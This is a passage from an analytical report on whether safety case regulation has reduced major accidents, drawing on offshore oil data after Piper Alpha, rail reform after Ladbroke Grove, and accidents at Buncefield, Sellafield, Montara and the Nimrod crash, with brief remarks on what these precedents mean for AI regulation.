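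The larger problem is that the disaster itself distorts any series that begins in 1988. If five offshore workers died in every ordinary year before and after Piper Alpha, the total for 1988 would be 172, and any later year would show a fall of 97%, even though the usual number of deaths had stayed the same.

A fairer comparison would average deaths over many years on each side of the disaster, but the result would still depend on whether 1988 is included. Piper Alpha adds about eight deaths a year to the average for the 21 years before the reform, and leaving it out removes the kind of accident the reform was meant to prevent.

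### Deaths and injuries

*Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022), published by the regulator, HSE, counts four worker deaths between 2012 and 2021. One worker fell from a height, one was doing routine lifeboat maintenance, one was trapped when something collapsed, and one drowned or was asphyxiated. HSE does not list fire or explosion as the cause of any of the deaths. Its counts exclude helicopter flights to and from platforms, which the aviation regulator oversees.

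HSE's injury counts and rates imply an average of about 29,000 full-time workers over the decade, so four deaths in ten years is about 1.4 a year per 100,000 workers.

This low rate is almost no evidence about the risk of a disaster. A disaster as deadly as Piper Alpha every 30 years, in a workforce of 30,000, would add on average about 19 deaths a year per 100,000 workers. That is more than 13 times the rate HSE recorded, but most decades would have no such disaster, so their recorded rates would not include these deaths.

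The rate of reported injuries fell from 469 per 100,000 workers in 2012 to 317 in 2021. Nearly all of the fall came before 2017, and the rate has moved up and down since then. The industry's trade association, OEUK, described a "gradual creep upwards of accidents" in its report on 2022, according to Out-Law. OEUK also reported that injury rates rose in 2024, with slips, trips and falls still the most common cause. A safety case is mainly about explosions, fires and collapses rather than accidents of this kind.

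### Leaks of oil and gas

Oil and gas leaks are a better indicator, because they are often the first step towards a major accident and there are enough of them to test statistically. HSE and the industry classify each leak as minor, significant or major.

| Releases from process equipment | 2012–2016 | 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 22 | 11 |
| Significant | 172 | 119 |
| Minor | 262 | 226 |

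Significant and major releases together fell by a third, from 194 to 130, while average production rose by about 5%. If leaks happen independently, a drop this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Ten years of leak data are therefore enough to detect a change that could not be detected from 31 years without a disaster.

Every platform had a safety case throughout the ten years in which the drop occurred, so the figures can't show what happened when the regime began. The release data in HSE's *Offshore statistics* go back only to 1992, four years after Piper Alpha and one year before the safety case regulations came into force, and there is no matching record from the 1980s.

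HSE also publishes a release rate, which looks less encouraging. It was 67 releases per million barrels of daily production in both 2012 and 2021. But the 2021 figure includes spills of substances such as helicopter fuel and diesel, which HSE did not count in 2012. If it covered only releases reportable under RIDDOR, the general British rules on reporting workplace accidents, the 2021 rate would be about 46.

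Progress seems to have stopped after that improvement. Operators reported 61 releases under RIDDOR in 2016 and 63 in 2021. The latest annual figures are in HSE's *Annual offshore statistics and regulatory activity report 2024* (2026). *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025), a summary by a safety trainer, reports 92 releases of all kinds in 2024, 57 of them reportable under RIDDOR. Nobody died offshore that year, and only two people had died in the previous decade.

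HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) gives a provisional total of 67 releases for 2025, down from 92, but 56 were reportable under RIDDOR, almost the same number as the year before. There were 17 releases in the first quarter of 2026. One was major, a leak of 500 kg of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

A release that HSE doesn't class as major can still be dangerous. HSE's provisional figures include no major releases in 2025, but in April that year 95.3 kg of gas escaped on Penguins, Shell's newest production vessel, less than three months after it started up. The release could have caused a fire or explosion, and HSE inspectors found "unsuitable plant design", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change ‘unsuitable’ North Sea platform design* (2026). Shell had received a warning about the design years earlier.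 The law would have required an accepted safety case before the vessel began operating.

### The evaluation of 1995

The Health and Safety Commission published an interim evaluation of the 1992 regulations in 1995. According to Baily, an HSE inspector, it estimated that the regime had reduced average individual risk (one worker's chance of being killed in a year) by about 70%.

This estimate is the closest thing to a measured effect of the regime, but it comes from risk models, not a count of deaths. The evaluators based it on a sample of figures from the operating companies. To produce such figures, an operator estimates the risk with its existing equipment, adds a valve or a blast wall, and estimates the risk again. If the model uses poor failure data or leaves out a way for the accident to happen, both estimates will be wrong. The companies also had an interest in showing the regulator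 that their spending had reduced the risk.

Some of the reduction may also have been promised rather than achieved at that stage. HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations, but it accepted many of them on the basis of improvements that operators had promised to make. In 1996, Baily listed making sure that operators kept those promises as one of the remaining challenges.

The evaluation's cost figures are firmer. Complying with the safety case regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion, at the low end of HSE's forecast. Carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations cost £2.3–2.6 billion. About 80% of that went on hardware, so the reform did make companies rebuild parts of their platforms.

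More than 70% of the workers the evaluators surveyed felt more confident about their safety now that every installation needed an accepted safety case. Managers valued their better understanding of risk, but worried about the paperwork and about how much to trust the risk calculations. Workers' confidence is a poor measure of safety, since the new requirement could make them feel safer without making them safer.

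Wilkinson cites an Aberdeen University study, also from 1995 and probably the research behind the same evaluation. It found greater awareness of risk, better safety management and better-targeted safety spending. A 1999 follow-up reached a similar overall conclusion. All these findings concern what companies did, and none shows a measured fall in major accidents.

### What inspectors found on the platforms

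If operators were following their safety cases, the equipment those cases relied on should have been in good condition. HSE checked this in Key Programme 3 (KP3), a series of inspections between 2004 and 2007. Inspectors visited about 100 installations to examine how operators maintained safety-critical equipment. They had become worried about the state of the platforms while working on gas leaks in the previous few years.

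Steinzor reports that inspectors rated the physical state of the plant "poor" on more than half the installations. They also tested the ventilation systems meant to seal the temporary refuge against smoke and gas. The systems failed to some degree in 64% of the tests. This equipment matters because smoke killed many of Piper Alpha's crew in the accommodation block.

Paperwork was part of the problem. Some performance standards were too general to measure, and one operator used the same standard on all its installations even though their systems differed. According to Steinzor, operators also relied too heavily on "operational risk assessments" to justify continuing to use worn or broken equipment.

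Paterson describes the same findings a little more favourably. Platform structures and the main equipment containing oil and gas were reasonably well controlled, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. Maintenance varied widely, even between the same company's platforms. HSE thought that engineers had lost influence inside the companies, and that senior managers did not understand the risk of operating with degraded equipment.

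KP3 is strong evidence that an accepted safety case did not keep a platform in good repair. It can't show whether platforms were in worse condition before 1988, since the old regulator's inspections were too superficial to provide a comparison.

Later inspections found similar weaknesses. HSE's inspectors score operators on subjects such as maintenance and evacuation. The share of scores that were poor or worse was 34% in 2020, 26% in 2021 and, according to Moore, 30% in 2024. HSE deliberately visits the more hazardous installations and the weaker operators more often, so these figures don't represent the whole industry. But maintenance, which had been KP3's main concern, was the most common problem in both 2021 and 2024.

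Between 2022 and 2024, HSE ran another inspection programme, on how senior managers at 13 production operators handled major hazards. HSE (2025) credits the programme with major safety improvements. Cedrec's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme* reports that HSE started the work after noticing a "stagnating safety record". HSE also found that companies were prepared to let their safety barriers deteriorate further instead of repairing them, which is similar to what inspectors had found nearly 20 years earlier.

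### Other possible causes

Even a clear fall in accidents would not prove that safety cases caused it, because much else changed at about the same time.

| Change | Date | How it could reduce deaths without a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown valves on pipelines | Required before Cullen reported in 1990 | Less gas can feed a fire |
| HSE replaced the Department of Energy | April 1991 | More inspectors and more money |
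| New platforms replaced old ones | Gradual | Designers could learn from Piper Alpha |
| Fewer people offshore | From about 33,700 full-time workers in 2014/15 to 22,000 in 2021 | Fewer people are exposed |

The effect of the shutdown valves is the hardest of these to separate from the effect of the regime. The valves deal directly with what made Piper Alpha so deadly, and operators would have had to fit them even if Cullen had never recommended a safety case.

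The usual way to separate a law's effect from other causes is to compare places that had the law with places that didn't. That is not possible within Britain, because every existing installation had the same safety case deadline in November 1995.

Some changes tended to make accidents more likely. Platforms aged, and low oil prices in the 1990s led companies to cut staff and maintenance. If these pressures raised the underlying risk, the regime could have succeeded even if the number of leaks stayed the same.

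Examples of what individual operators did are more helpful here than national totals. Wilkinson describes one company that, in anticipation of the safety case regulations, built a separate platform for its workers' accommodation and linked it to the main complex with a 70-metre bridge. The company based the bridge's length on a calculation of how far the effects of a burst gas riser would reach.

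The company moved people away from a potential major accident because it had to analyse one. Neither the shutdown valves nor the number of inspectors can explain that decision. Wilkinson supports safety cases and may have picked his best examples, but they still show how the regime could save lives, though not how many it saved.

### Norway and the United States

Norway and the United States have also had no offshore accident with 100 deaths since 1988. Norway combined risk assessment with detailed rules. The United States kept a mainly prescriptive system and had not adopted the safety case in the Gulf of Mexico by 2024, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Regulating and Managing Offshore Energy Health and Safety* (2024). Because these two countries regulated differently from Britain and have the same record, that record is weak evidence that Britain's safety case regime reduced major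 accidents.

Steinzor compares everyday injuries, using figures from the International Association of Drilling Contractors. Combining the three years she reports gives these totals:

| Drilling, 2007–2009 | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| All recorded injuries per 200,000 hours | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Injuries needing time off, per 200,000 hours | 0.19 | 0.32 |

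Europe did better on deaths and on all recorded injuries, but worse on injuries that required time off work. Steinzor concludes that the gap was smaller than people would expect from the British system's reputation.

The comparison can't support much more than that. Companies submitted the figures voluntarily and nobody audited them. "European waters" covers more than the British sector, and doctors' willingness to recommend time off may differ between countries. The figures also stop just before April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico showed that low injury rates are weak evidence about the risk of a blowout. Steinzor herself warns that everyday injuries are a poor guide to major accidents.

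Norway's regulator, Havtil, publishes a more relevant measure, the number of near-misses that could have become major accidents. It counted 34 in 2025, excluding those involving helicopters, and says the level has been stable since 2013. It also counted five leaks of oil or gas that did not ignite. That figure is not comparable with the 67 releases from British platforms, because the British total includes small spills of diesel and lubricating oil. Progress has slowed under both regimes.

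### Critics and defenders

Steinzor argued in 2011 that the United States should not copy the British system. One of her main objections was secrecy, since only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative may see a full safety case. Outsiders therefore can't check whether platforms with better safety cases have fewer leaks, which would be one of the most direct tests of the regime.

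Steinzor also objects to the level of risk that HSE tolerates. HSE's guidance gave 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest tolerable risk of death for an individual worker. In a workforce of 30,000, that would allow 30 deaths a year, far more than the industry has. But she treats this limit as the target. An operator below the limit must still meet the ALARP test, which requires it to reduce risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

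Her argument about money has a similar weakness. She says operators need to spend no more than £1 million to save a life, and contrasts this with the $8.8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency used. Yet she also reports that the British test is generally six times the value of a life. That comes to £6 million, or about $9.5 million at her exchange rate, slightly more than the American figure.

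Thompson and Taylor, consultants at a firm that works on safety cases, made a different criticism in 2018. They support the regime but believe it has turned into the box-ticking that Cullen wanted to avoid. The number of separate regulations in the safety case rules grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Documents of 800 to 1,000 pages now cover details such as washbasins and room temperature, because the safety case must show that the operator complies with other laws that require them. Thompson and Taylor ask whether anyone has evidence that the extra rules reduced risk.

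Cullen wanted a company's own staff to write most of its safety case, but Baily reported in 1996 that onshore project teams had generally managed the work, with extensive help from consultants. Offshore workers often found it hard to relate the resulting documents to their daily jobs.

HSE tried to correct some of this in 2005. According to Paterson, it had found that making operators resubmit their safety cases every three years brought diminishing returns. New regulations instead required a thorough review every five years, and operators no longer had to have an accepted safety case accepted again unless they made a material change. HSE also told operators to rely less on consultants and to use complex risk calculations only where the risks justified them. Steinzor regards the longer interval as a loosening of the rules. The change also fits Steve Tombs and David Whyte's charge that the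 Robens approach became a blueprint for deregulation. The new rules came into force while KP3 inspectors were still finding neglected equipment.

Defenders of the regime accept many of these problems. Wilkinson wrote in 2002 that major accidents are so rare that a definitive judgement would have to wait for historians. Until then, he relied on the "near universal opinion" of managers and most workers, and on HSE's experience in several industries. He thought the faults lay in how people applied the idea rather than in the idea itself.

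Paterson reaches a similar verdict after considering KP3. He finds the neglect of equipment "deeply troublesome" and thinks it could have led to a serious accident. But he asks what would replace the safety case, since no regulator could write detailed rules for an industry even more complex than the one Cullen examined. He argues instead for a regulator that looks for the risks companies overlook, especially when they are trying to save money. He also cautions that no major disaster has yet tested the regime.

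Paterson's defence is more convincing for safety cases than for the regime as a whole, because inspection and penalties did not stop operators from letting safety-critical equipment deteriorate for years. HSE did find and publish the problem, which the Department of Energy's inspectors had failed to do on Piper Alpha.

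## Major accidents where a safety case was already in force

Safety cases and safety reports have not always prevented major accidents. Between 1994 and 2009, official investigators examined serious accidents at an oil refinery, on a railway, on a North Sea platform, at a nuclear reprocessing plant, at a fuel depot and at an Australian oil well. The law already required a safety case or safety report for every operation that failed except the Australian well, which fell largely outside the safety case regime.

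The investigations revealed four kinds of failure, and most of the accidents involved more than one:

- **Missing hazard.** The company had not foreseen the accident or had underestimated it.
- **Neglected control.** The company had a suitable precaution but did not maintain it or carry it out.
- **Drift.** The plant changed, and nobody properly reassessed the risk.
- **Weak review.** The regulator, or another company acting as reviewer, missed a problem or did not press for a remedy.

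### Neglected controls at Sellafield and on Brent Bravo

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, the site once called Windscale, dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 the operator discovered that about 83 cubic metres of the dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed concrete cell. HSE, which then included the nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the leak had probably started by August 2004.

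The plant had a nuclear site licence, so it needed an adequate safety case. Its designers had also planned for leaks, with a steel lining in the cell to hold escaped liquid and a sump where instruments and regular samples should have revealed it. But staff had grown used to unreliable alarms, and nobody followed up samples that contained uranium.

In 2006 a court fined the operator £500,000 after it pleaded guilty to breaking three licence conditions, covering operating instructions, safety equipment and leaks. The charges did not include Condition 23, which requires an adequate safety case, so the prosecution was about how the company ran the plant.

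Drift from the original design also contributed to the leak. The pipe broke from metal fatigue because it was attached to a tank that hung freely so that staff could weigh it, and a design change had let the tank move more than the original calculations assumed. Although one precaution against leaks failed, the cell held the liquid, nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped from the building.

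In September 2003, two workers on Shell's Brent Bravo platform went down inside one of its concrete legs to look at a temporary patch on a corroded pipe. Hydrocarbons escaped from the pipe, and the gas killed both men. It could also have exploded in the enclosed space, so this was a potential major accident as well as a fatal one.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted safety cases for all existing offshore platforms by the end of 1995, so Shell's Brent Bravo platform already had one when two men died in an accident there in 2003. Shell pleaded guilty to safety offences, and the court fined it £900,000. In 2006 a fatal accident inquiry, a Scottish court hearing into the causes of a death, found that a proper repair could have saved the men. HSE's KP3 inspections, which began the year after the accident, found neglected equipment on many other platforms.

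### Drift at Milford Haven

In July 1994 a thunderstorm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff tried to keep one unit running, but a valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid backed up and overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A corroded pipe then broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none seriously.

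HSE's investigators found that the company had changed the system for emptying the drum without fully assessing the effect. After the change, the system could not remove liquid quickly enough. Operators in the control room also received too much information of the wrong kind. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms.

The CIMAH regulations of 1984 required the refinery to submit a safety report, but HSE did not have to accept it. The main findings concerned the plant, the alarms and the company's management, and did not trace the explosion to an error in the report. But a safety report is accurate only for the plant it describes, so it becomes less reliable when the plant is changed and nobody fully assesses the change.

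Wilkinson wrote in 2002 that inspectors often found differences between an installation and its safety case. Some well-run installations had poor safety cases, and some safety cases made poor installations look better than they were. Regulators might check an installation thoroughly before accepting its safety case, especially a new installation, but in other cases they did much of the checking afterwards, so acceptance did not always mean that an installation had been thoroughly checked.

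### The explosion that nobody planned for at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol arriving by pipeline overfilled a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the control room showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place. More than 250,000 litres of petrol spilled. The vapour spread beyond the site and exploded, injuring 43 people.

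The depot was in the higher tier of the COMAH regulations, so its operator had to submit a safety report. The authorities had to examine the report and tell the operator their conclusions, but the regulations did not require formal acceptance, as offshore law does.

Overfilling was a familiar hazard, so the tank had a gauge, alarms and a switch, but controls were neglected here too. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the explosion, and the company had not dealt with the cause.

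The official investigation also found that Buncefield's operators and the authorities had expected a serious accident to be a fire, and had not planned for a vapour cloud explosion of that size. Similar explosions had happened at fuel depots in New Jersey in 1983 and in France in 1991. Even so, scientists could not at first explain why the blast was so strong. Later research suggested that trees and bushes around the site had made the flames travel faster.

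Working switches and gauges would have prevented the accident, even though the safety planning underestimated its consequences. That underestimate still mattered, because the expected size of an accident affects how much a company spends on preventing it, where planners allow buildings and what the emergency services prepare for.

### Safety cases on the privatised railway

Britain introduced rail safety cases as it broke up the state-owned British Rail, which had run both the tracks and the trains. The first rail safety case regulations came into force five weeks before a new company, Railtrack, took over the tracks and signals in April 1994. Private companies later took over the trains.

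Buhl and colleagues list transport among the sectors where safety cases emerged after accidents. The 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash, which killed 35 people, was recent when the railway regulations were introduced, but their timing suggests that the break-up of British Rail was at least as important. Sujan and colleagues also find that major economic, organisational and technological changes influenced how industries adopted safety cases, as did accidents. They describe safety cases as a flexible way to keep complex and fragmented industries safe.

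Under the new arrangement, HSE accepted Railtrack's own safety case, but Railtrack had to judge those of the train companies. This was an obvious weakness, because the companies paid to use Railtrack's tracks and Railtrack was partly responsible for some of the risks, such as a badly placed signal.

### Lord Cullen's findings on Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), today's railway regulator. It was the ninth time in just over five years that a driver had passed that signal at red, according to *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, an article by the trade union law firm Thompsons.

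Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. His first report, in June 2001, dealt with the crash itself. The signal that the driver passed at red was hard to see, partly because overhead electrical equipment obscured it. The driver had qualified less than two weeks earlier, and Cullen found serious faults in the way Thames Trains had trained him.

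Ladbroke Grove was mainly a case of neglected controls. The industry knew well that drivers sometimes passed red signals. Railtrack was supposed to convene specialists to examine a signal that caused repeated trouble, but it had not done so properly for the signal involved in the accident. It had also failed to act on recommendations from inquiries into earlier incidents in the area.

Thames Trains had considered a system that would automatically stop a train at a red signal, but a cost-benefit study found that its cost far exceeded its benefit. British safety law allows this reasoning because the ALARP test takes cost into account. A company can therefore identify a hazard correctly and still reject a control that would have prevented an accident.

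Cullen also found that the railway inspectors, who were part of HSE, had too few resources, did not pursue problems vigorously enough and trusted the companies too much. After Piper Alpha, he had recommended that HSE replace a similarly weak offshore regulator, but HSE also failed to act on a known danger before the Ladbroke Grove crash.

### What changed after the crash

The government had fixed one problem before Cullen reported. Railtrack had been judging the safety cases of the train companies, which were its own customers. New regulations that came into force at the end of 2000 made HSE responsible for accepting every train company's safety case instead.

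Cullen's second report, on safety management and regulation, followed on 20 September 2001. The government accepted all 74 recommendations immediately, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. They led to an independent accident investigation branch and a new industry safety body. None called for abolishing safety cases. Railtrack went into administration two weeks after the report, and Network Rail later replaced it.

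Three public inquiries followed the crash, including a joint one on train protection that Cullen led with the engineer John Uff. The three inquiries made 200 recommendations in total, 28 of them about train protection. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the industry and government had closed or otherwise addressed all of them before a review by Pam Warren, a survivor of the crash.

### Why Britain replaced the rail safety case

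The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 came into force in two stages, in April and October 2006. They ended the rail safety case regime seven years after the Ladbroke Grove crash, but the crash was not the main reason.

The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) attributes Britain's replacement of the railway safety case to a 2004 EU directive. The directive aimed to make safety rules similar across member states so that companies could run trains across borders in a single market. Britain adopted its requirement that each main-line operator have a safety management system, which is a set of written arrangements for controlling risks, and a certificate showing that the regulator had accepted the system.

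The Department for Transport's later *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) places more emphasis on cutting regulation. It describes the directive as an opportunity to make "significant deregulatory changes" and says the government replaced a "detailed safety case regime" with a "similar requirement". The two explanations are compatible, since the directive required Britain to change its law and ministers could use the occasion to simplify it. Neither document says the regime was replaced because safety cases had failed.

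The change ended a requirement in the 2000 regulations that train operators comply with the safety case of the company that ran the tracks. The Department for Transport reports that Network Rail was particularly worried about losing this provision. The government replied that keeping it would break the directive, which required companies to cooperate as equals. The government added specific duties and guidance to explain how this cooperation would work.

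Other parts of the reform did not simply replace detailed rules with general goals. The Health and Safety Commission kept separate regulations for safety-critical work, such as driving or signalling, partly because of public expectations. Most respondents to the consultation had doubted that these were needed, because they thought the general duties on staff competence would be enough. Some of the regulations carried out Cullen's recommendations on staff fatigue and competence.

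Heritage railways, which run historic trains for tourists, objected for a different reason. Inspectors had previously approved their new equipment, mostly without charge. Under the new system, a competent person had to verify any equipment that would significantly increase the risk. The small railways feared having to hire specialists and buy insurance. They wanted the regulator to keep approving their equipment, which shows that companies do not always prefer to judge their own safety.

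The replacement also kept the most important power over main-line operators. They cannot run without a certificate or authorisation from the Office of Rail and Road, which can revoke it. Tramways and slower railways need a safety management system but no certificate.

Buhl and colleagues' description of rail safety cases was out of date, but the regulator still had to approve a similar document before a main-line company could run trains. Rail is therefore a reasonable precedent for AI proposals that require a regulator's approval in advance, but a poor one for requiring a safety case in particular, because the government decided that another document could serve much the same purpose.

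### Did the railways become less safe?

Railway safety improved after the safety case regulations ended in 2006, whereas it might have worsened if safety cases had been essential to it. While the regulations were in force, crashes at Southall, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar killed 49 people. From March 2007 until a derailment in Scotland in August 2020, no passenger died in a train accident on the main-line network.

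By the end of 2003 the rail industry had fitted equipment that automatically brakes trains at many red signals, which directly addresses the cause of the Ladbroke Grove crash. Operators had also replaced many old carriages with stronger ones. These changes began under the safety case regime and continued to prevent deaths after it ended, so the railway accident record doesn't show that safety cases made railways dangerous.

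The years without an offshore disaster do not by themselves show that the offshore safety case worked, because railway safety improved after the railways' safety cases were removed.

The government's own evaluation does not settle the question either. The Department for Transport drew on a four-year independent study, finished in 2010. It found that the new regulations had met most of their objectives or were on the way to meeting them. In a 2015 survey, 71% of respondents agreed that the regulations were working well. But the survey had only 56 respondents, while the regulations covered about 338 companies and other bodies, and the respondents were judging rules that applied to their own work.

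### The Montara well

In August 2009, oil and gas began escaping from a well in the Montara field, off north-west Australia. All 69 people on the site got away safely, but the well leaked for 74 days. A government commission of inquiry led by David Borthwick found that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it. The operator, PTTEP Australasia, had not tested the cement properly and had installed only one of two planned pressure caps.

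Wilkinson describes how Australia adopted safety cases for its offshore industry after considering Cullen's Piper Alpha report. The national safety regulator had accepted a safety case for the West Atlas, the drilling rig working at Montara when the well blew out. That alone does not show that the safety case was at fault.

But the Northern Territory's resources department, not the national regulator, was responsible for the integrity of the well. It approved the operator's well plans under separate regulations, and the commission strongly criticised it for doing so without enough scrutiny. The weak review was therefore mainly outside the safety case system.

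The safety case for the rig at Montara had to show how the people on board would be protected in a blowout, and the successful evacuation is consistent with its having helped. It did not have to show that the well was sound. Montara is therefore better evidence about what a safety case regime should cover than about whether safety cases work. Australia made the national regulator responsible for well integrity in 2011.

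### Comparing the accidents

| Accident | Deaths | Safety case or report | Main failure | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, 1994 | 0 | Safety report; no acceptance required | Drift | Neglected control |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | 31 | HSE accepted Railtrack's case; Railtrack accepted Thames Trains' | Neglected control | Weak review |
| Brent Bravo, 2003 | 2 | Accepted safety case | Neglected control | None established |
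| THORP, found 2005 | 0 | Required by the site licence | Neglected control | Drift |
| Buncefield, 2005 | 0 | Safety report; no acceptance required | Neglected control | Missing hazard |
| Montara, 2009 | 0 | Accepted for the rig, but not responsible for the well's integrity | Weak review of the well plans | Neglected control |

The accidents at Ladbroke Grove and Brent Bravo show that an accepted safety case does not guarantee safety. However, a list of accidents cannot show whether safety cases reduce the number of accidents.

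Suppose the law requires safety cases at 1,000 sites, which would otherwise have 20 major accidents in ten years. If safety cases prevent 18 of these accidents, investigators will study two. If safety cases prevent none, they will study 20. In both situations, every accident happens at a site with a safety case, so that fact doesn't show how many accidents safety cases prevented. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many accidents would have happened without the law.

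These accidents matter to a government considering safety cases, because it would have to rely on real companies and inspectors to carry them out. Defenders could fairly reply that most of these companies did not do what they had promised, so the accidents do not count against the idea of a safety case. But if every accident counts as a misuse of the method, no accident could ever be evidence against it.

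Neglected controls appear in all six accidents, but their role may also be overstated. Investigators look hard for neglect after an accident, and they would find some at many sites that never have one, as the KP3 inspections showed. The pattern is therefore only tentative evidence that checking equipment and working practices is at least as important as reviewing documents.

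## The Nimrod crash and Haddon-Cave's criticism of safety cases

In most of the accidents described so far, a company had a suitable precaution and neglected it. The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 is stronger evidence about safety cases, because the aircraft's safety case was wrong about the equipment involved in the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. He also proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases", a term some AI researchers now use for something else.

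### How fuel reached a hot pipe

Nimrod XV230 was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment, so they could give only the most probable explanation.

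The source of ignition is the best-established part of the account of the crash. SPE explains that a duct carried hot air between the engines so that the crew could shut one down and restart it in flight. The duct ran through the bottom of a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay, close to fuel pipes, and could reach about 400 degrees.

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from a tank that overflowed during refuelling. It would have escaped through a valve further forward, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped back in through joints and seals. He thought the next most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling inside the bay. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

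According to Haddon-Cave, the manufacturers created this danger in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air conditioning unit that used hot air from the duct in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. By the time of the crash, the hot duct had been there for about 37 years, and the most likely route for fuel to reach it had existed for about 17.

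If the fuel came from an overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* points out that the valve and the duct worked as designed, and that the crew and maintainers did their jobs correctly. Checking each part separately would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to consider how the parts affected one another, which is a large part of what a safety case is for.

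### Who wrote the safety case

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

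BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

BAE Systems handed the work over to the ministry at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open, and gave the impression that it had finished the task. The figures were in its reports, but QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

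In the third phase, the ministry's team itself assessed the hazards that were still open and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave later described the safety case as entirely outsourced, but his Review shows that the ministry's staff made this last mistake.

The finished safety case contained basic errors, several of which the Military Aviation Authority lists in its manual.

| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
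|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | Detection and suppression equipment | Neither |
| Hot-air duct | In use only when starting engines | In routine use throughout flight |
| Insulation on the hot pipes | Keeps their surfaces cooler | Gaps, bare sections and poor condition |
| Leak from a fuel coupling | Once in a million flying hours | 30 leaks a year in 1988 |
| Overflow valve ahead of the bay | Not identified as a danger to the bay | Known to release fuel during refuelling |

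The fourth row shows how far the estimate was from experience. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. The gap would be smaller if the rate applied to each coupling separately, but the authority still considers the estimate far too optimistic. By 2006 the leaks on operational aircraft had reached about one a fortnight.

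Aircrew could have corrected the second row immediately. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a belief in all three organisations that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were writing down something everyone already knew.

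Thirty years without this accident was weak evidence, for the same reason that the offshore industry's years without another Piper Alpha are. The aircraft had also changed over that time. It had been able to refuel in the air for only part of it, its parts were ageing, and the RAF was using it more heavily in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. The hot-air duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004, a warning that came four months before the safety case was finished.

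The crash had other causes besides the safety case. A 1998 report had warned of low staffing and declining experience, according to *The Nimrod Review*. The ministry's logistics organisation still had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Delays to a replacement aircraft also kept XV230 flying when it would otherwise probably have been scrapped or taken out of service for conversion.

Haddon-Cave was certain that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. He had good reason to think it would have identified the danger, since hazard H73 was already on the list and aircrew knew how the duct worked. But the ministry, which was under pressure to save money, would also have had to modify the aircraft or restrict its use, and nobody can be sure it would have done so.

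BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for failures to follow its own procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The Ministry of Defence also apologised.

### Twelve criticisms of military safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought the problem extended well beyond the Nimrod. He made twelve criticisms of military safety cases in general:

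1. They were long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, often to justify a consultant's invoice.
2. Their language was obscure.
3. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
4. For older equipment, they were often little more than an excavation of design documents from decades earlier.
5. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants to write them, some of whom may never have seen the equipment.
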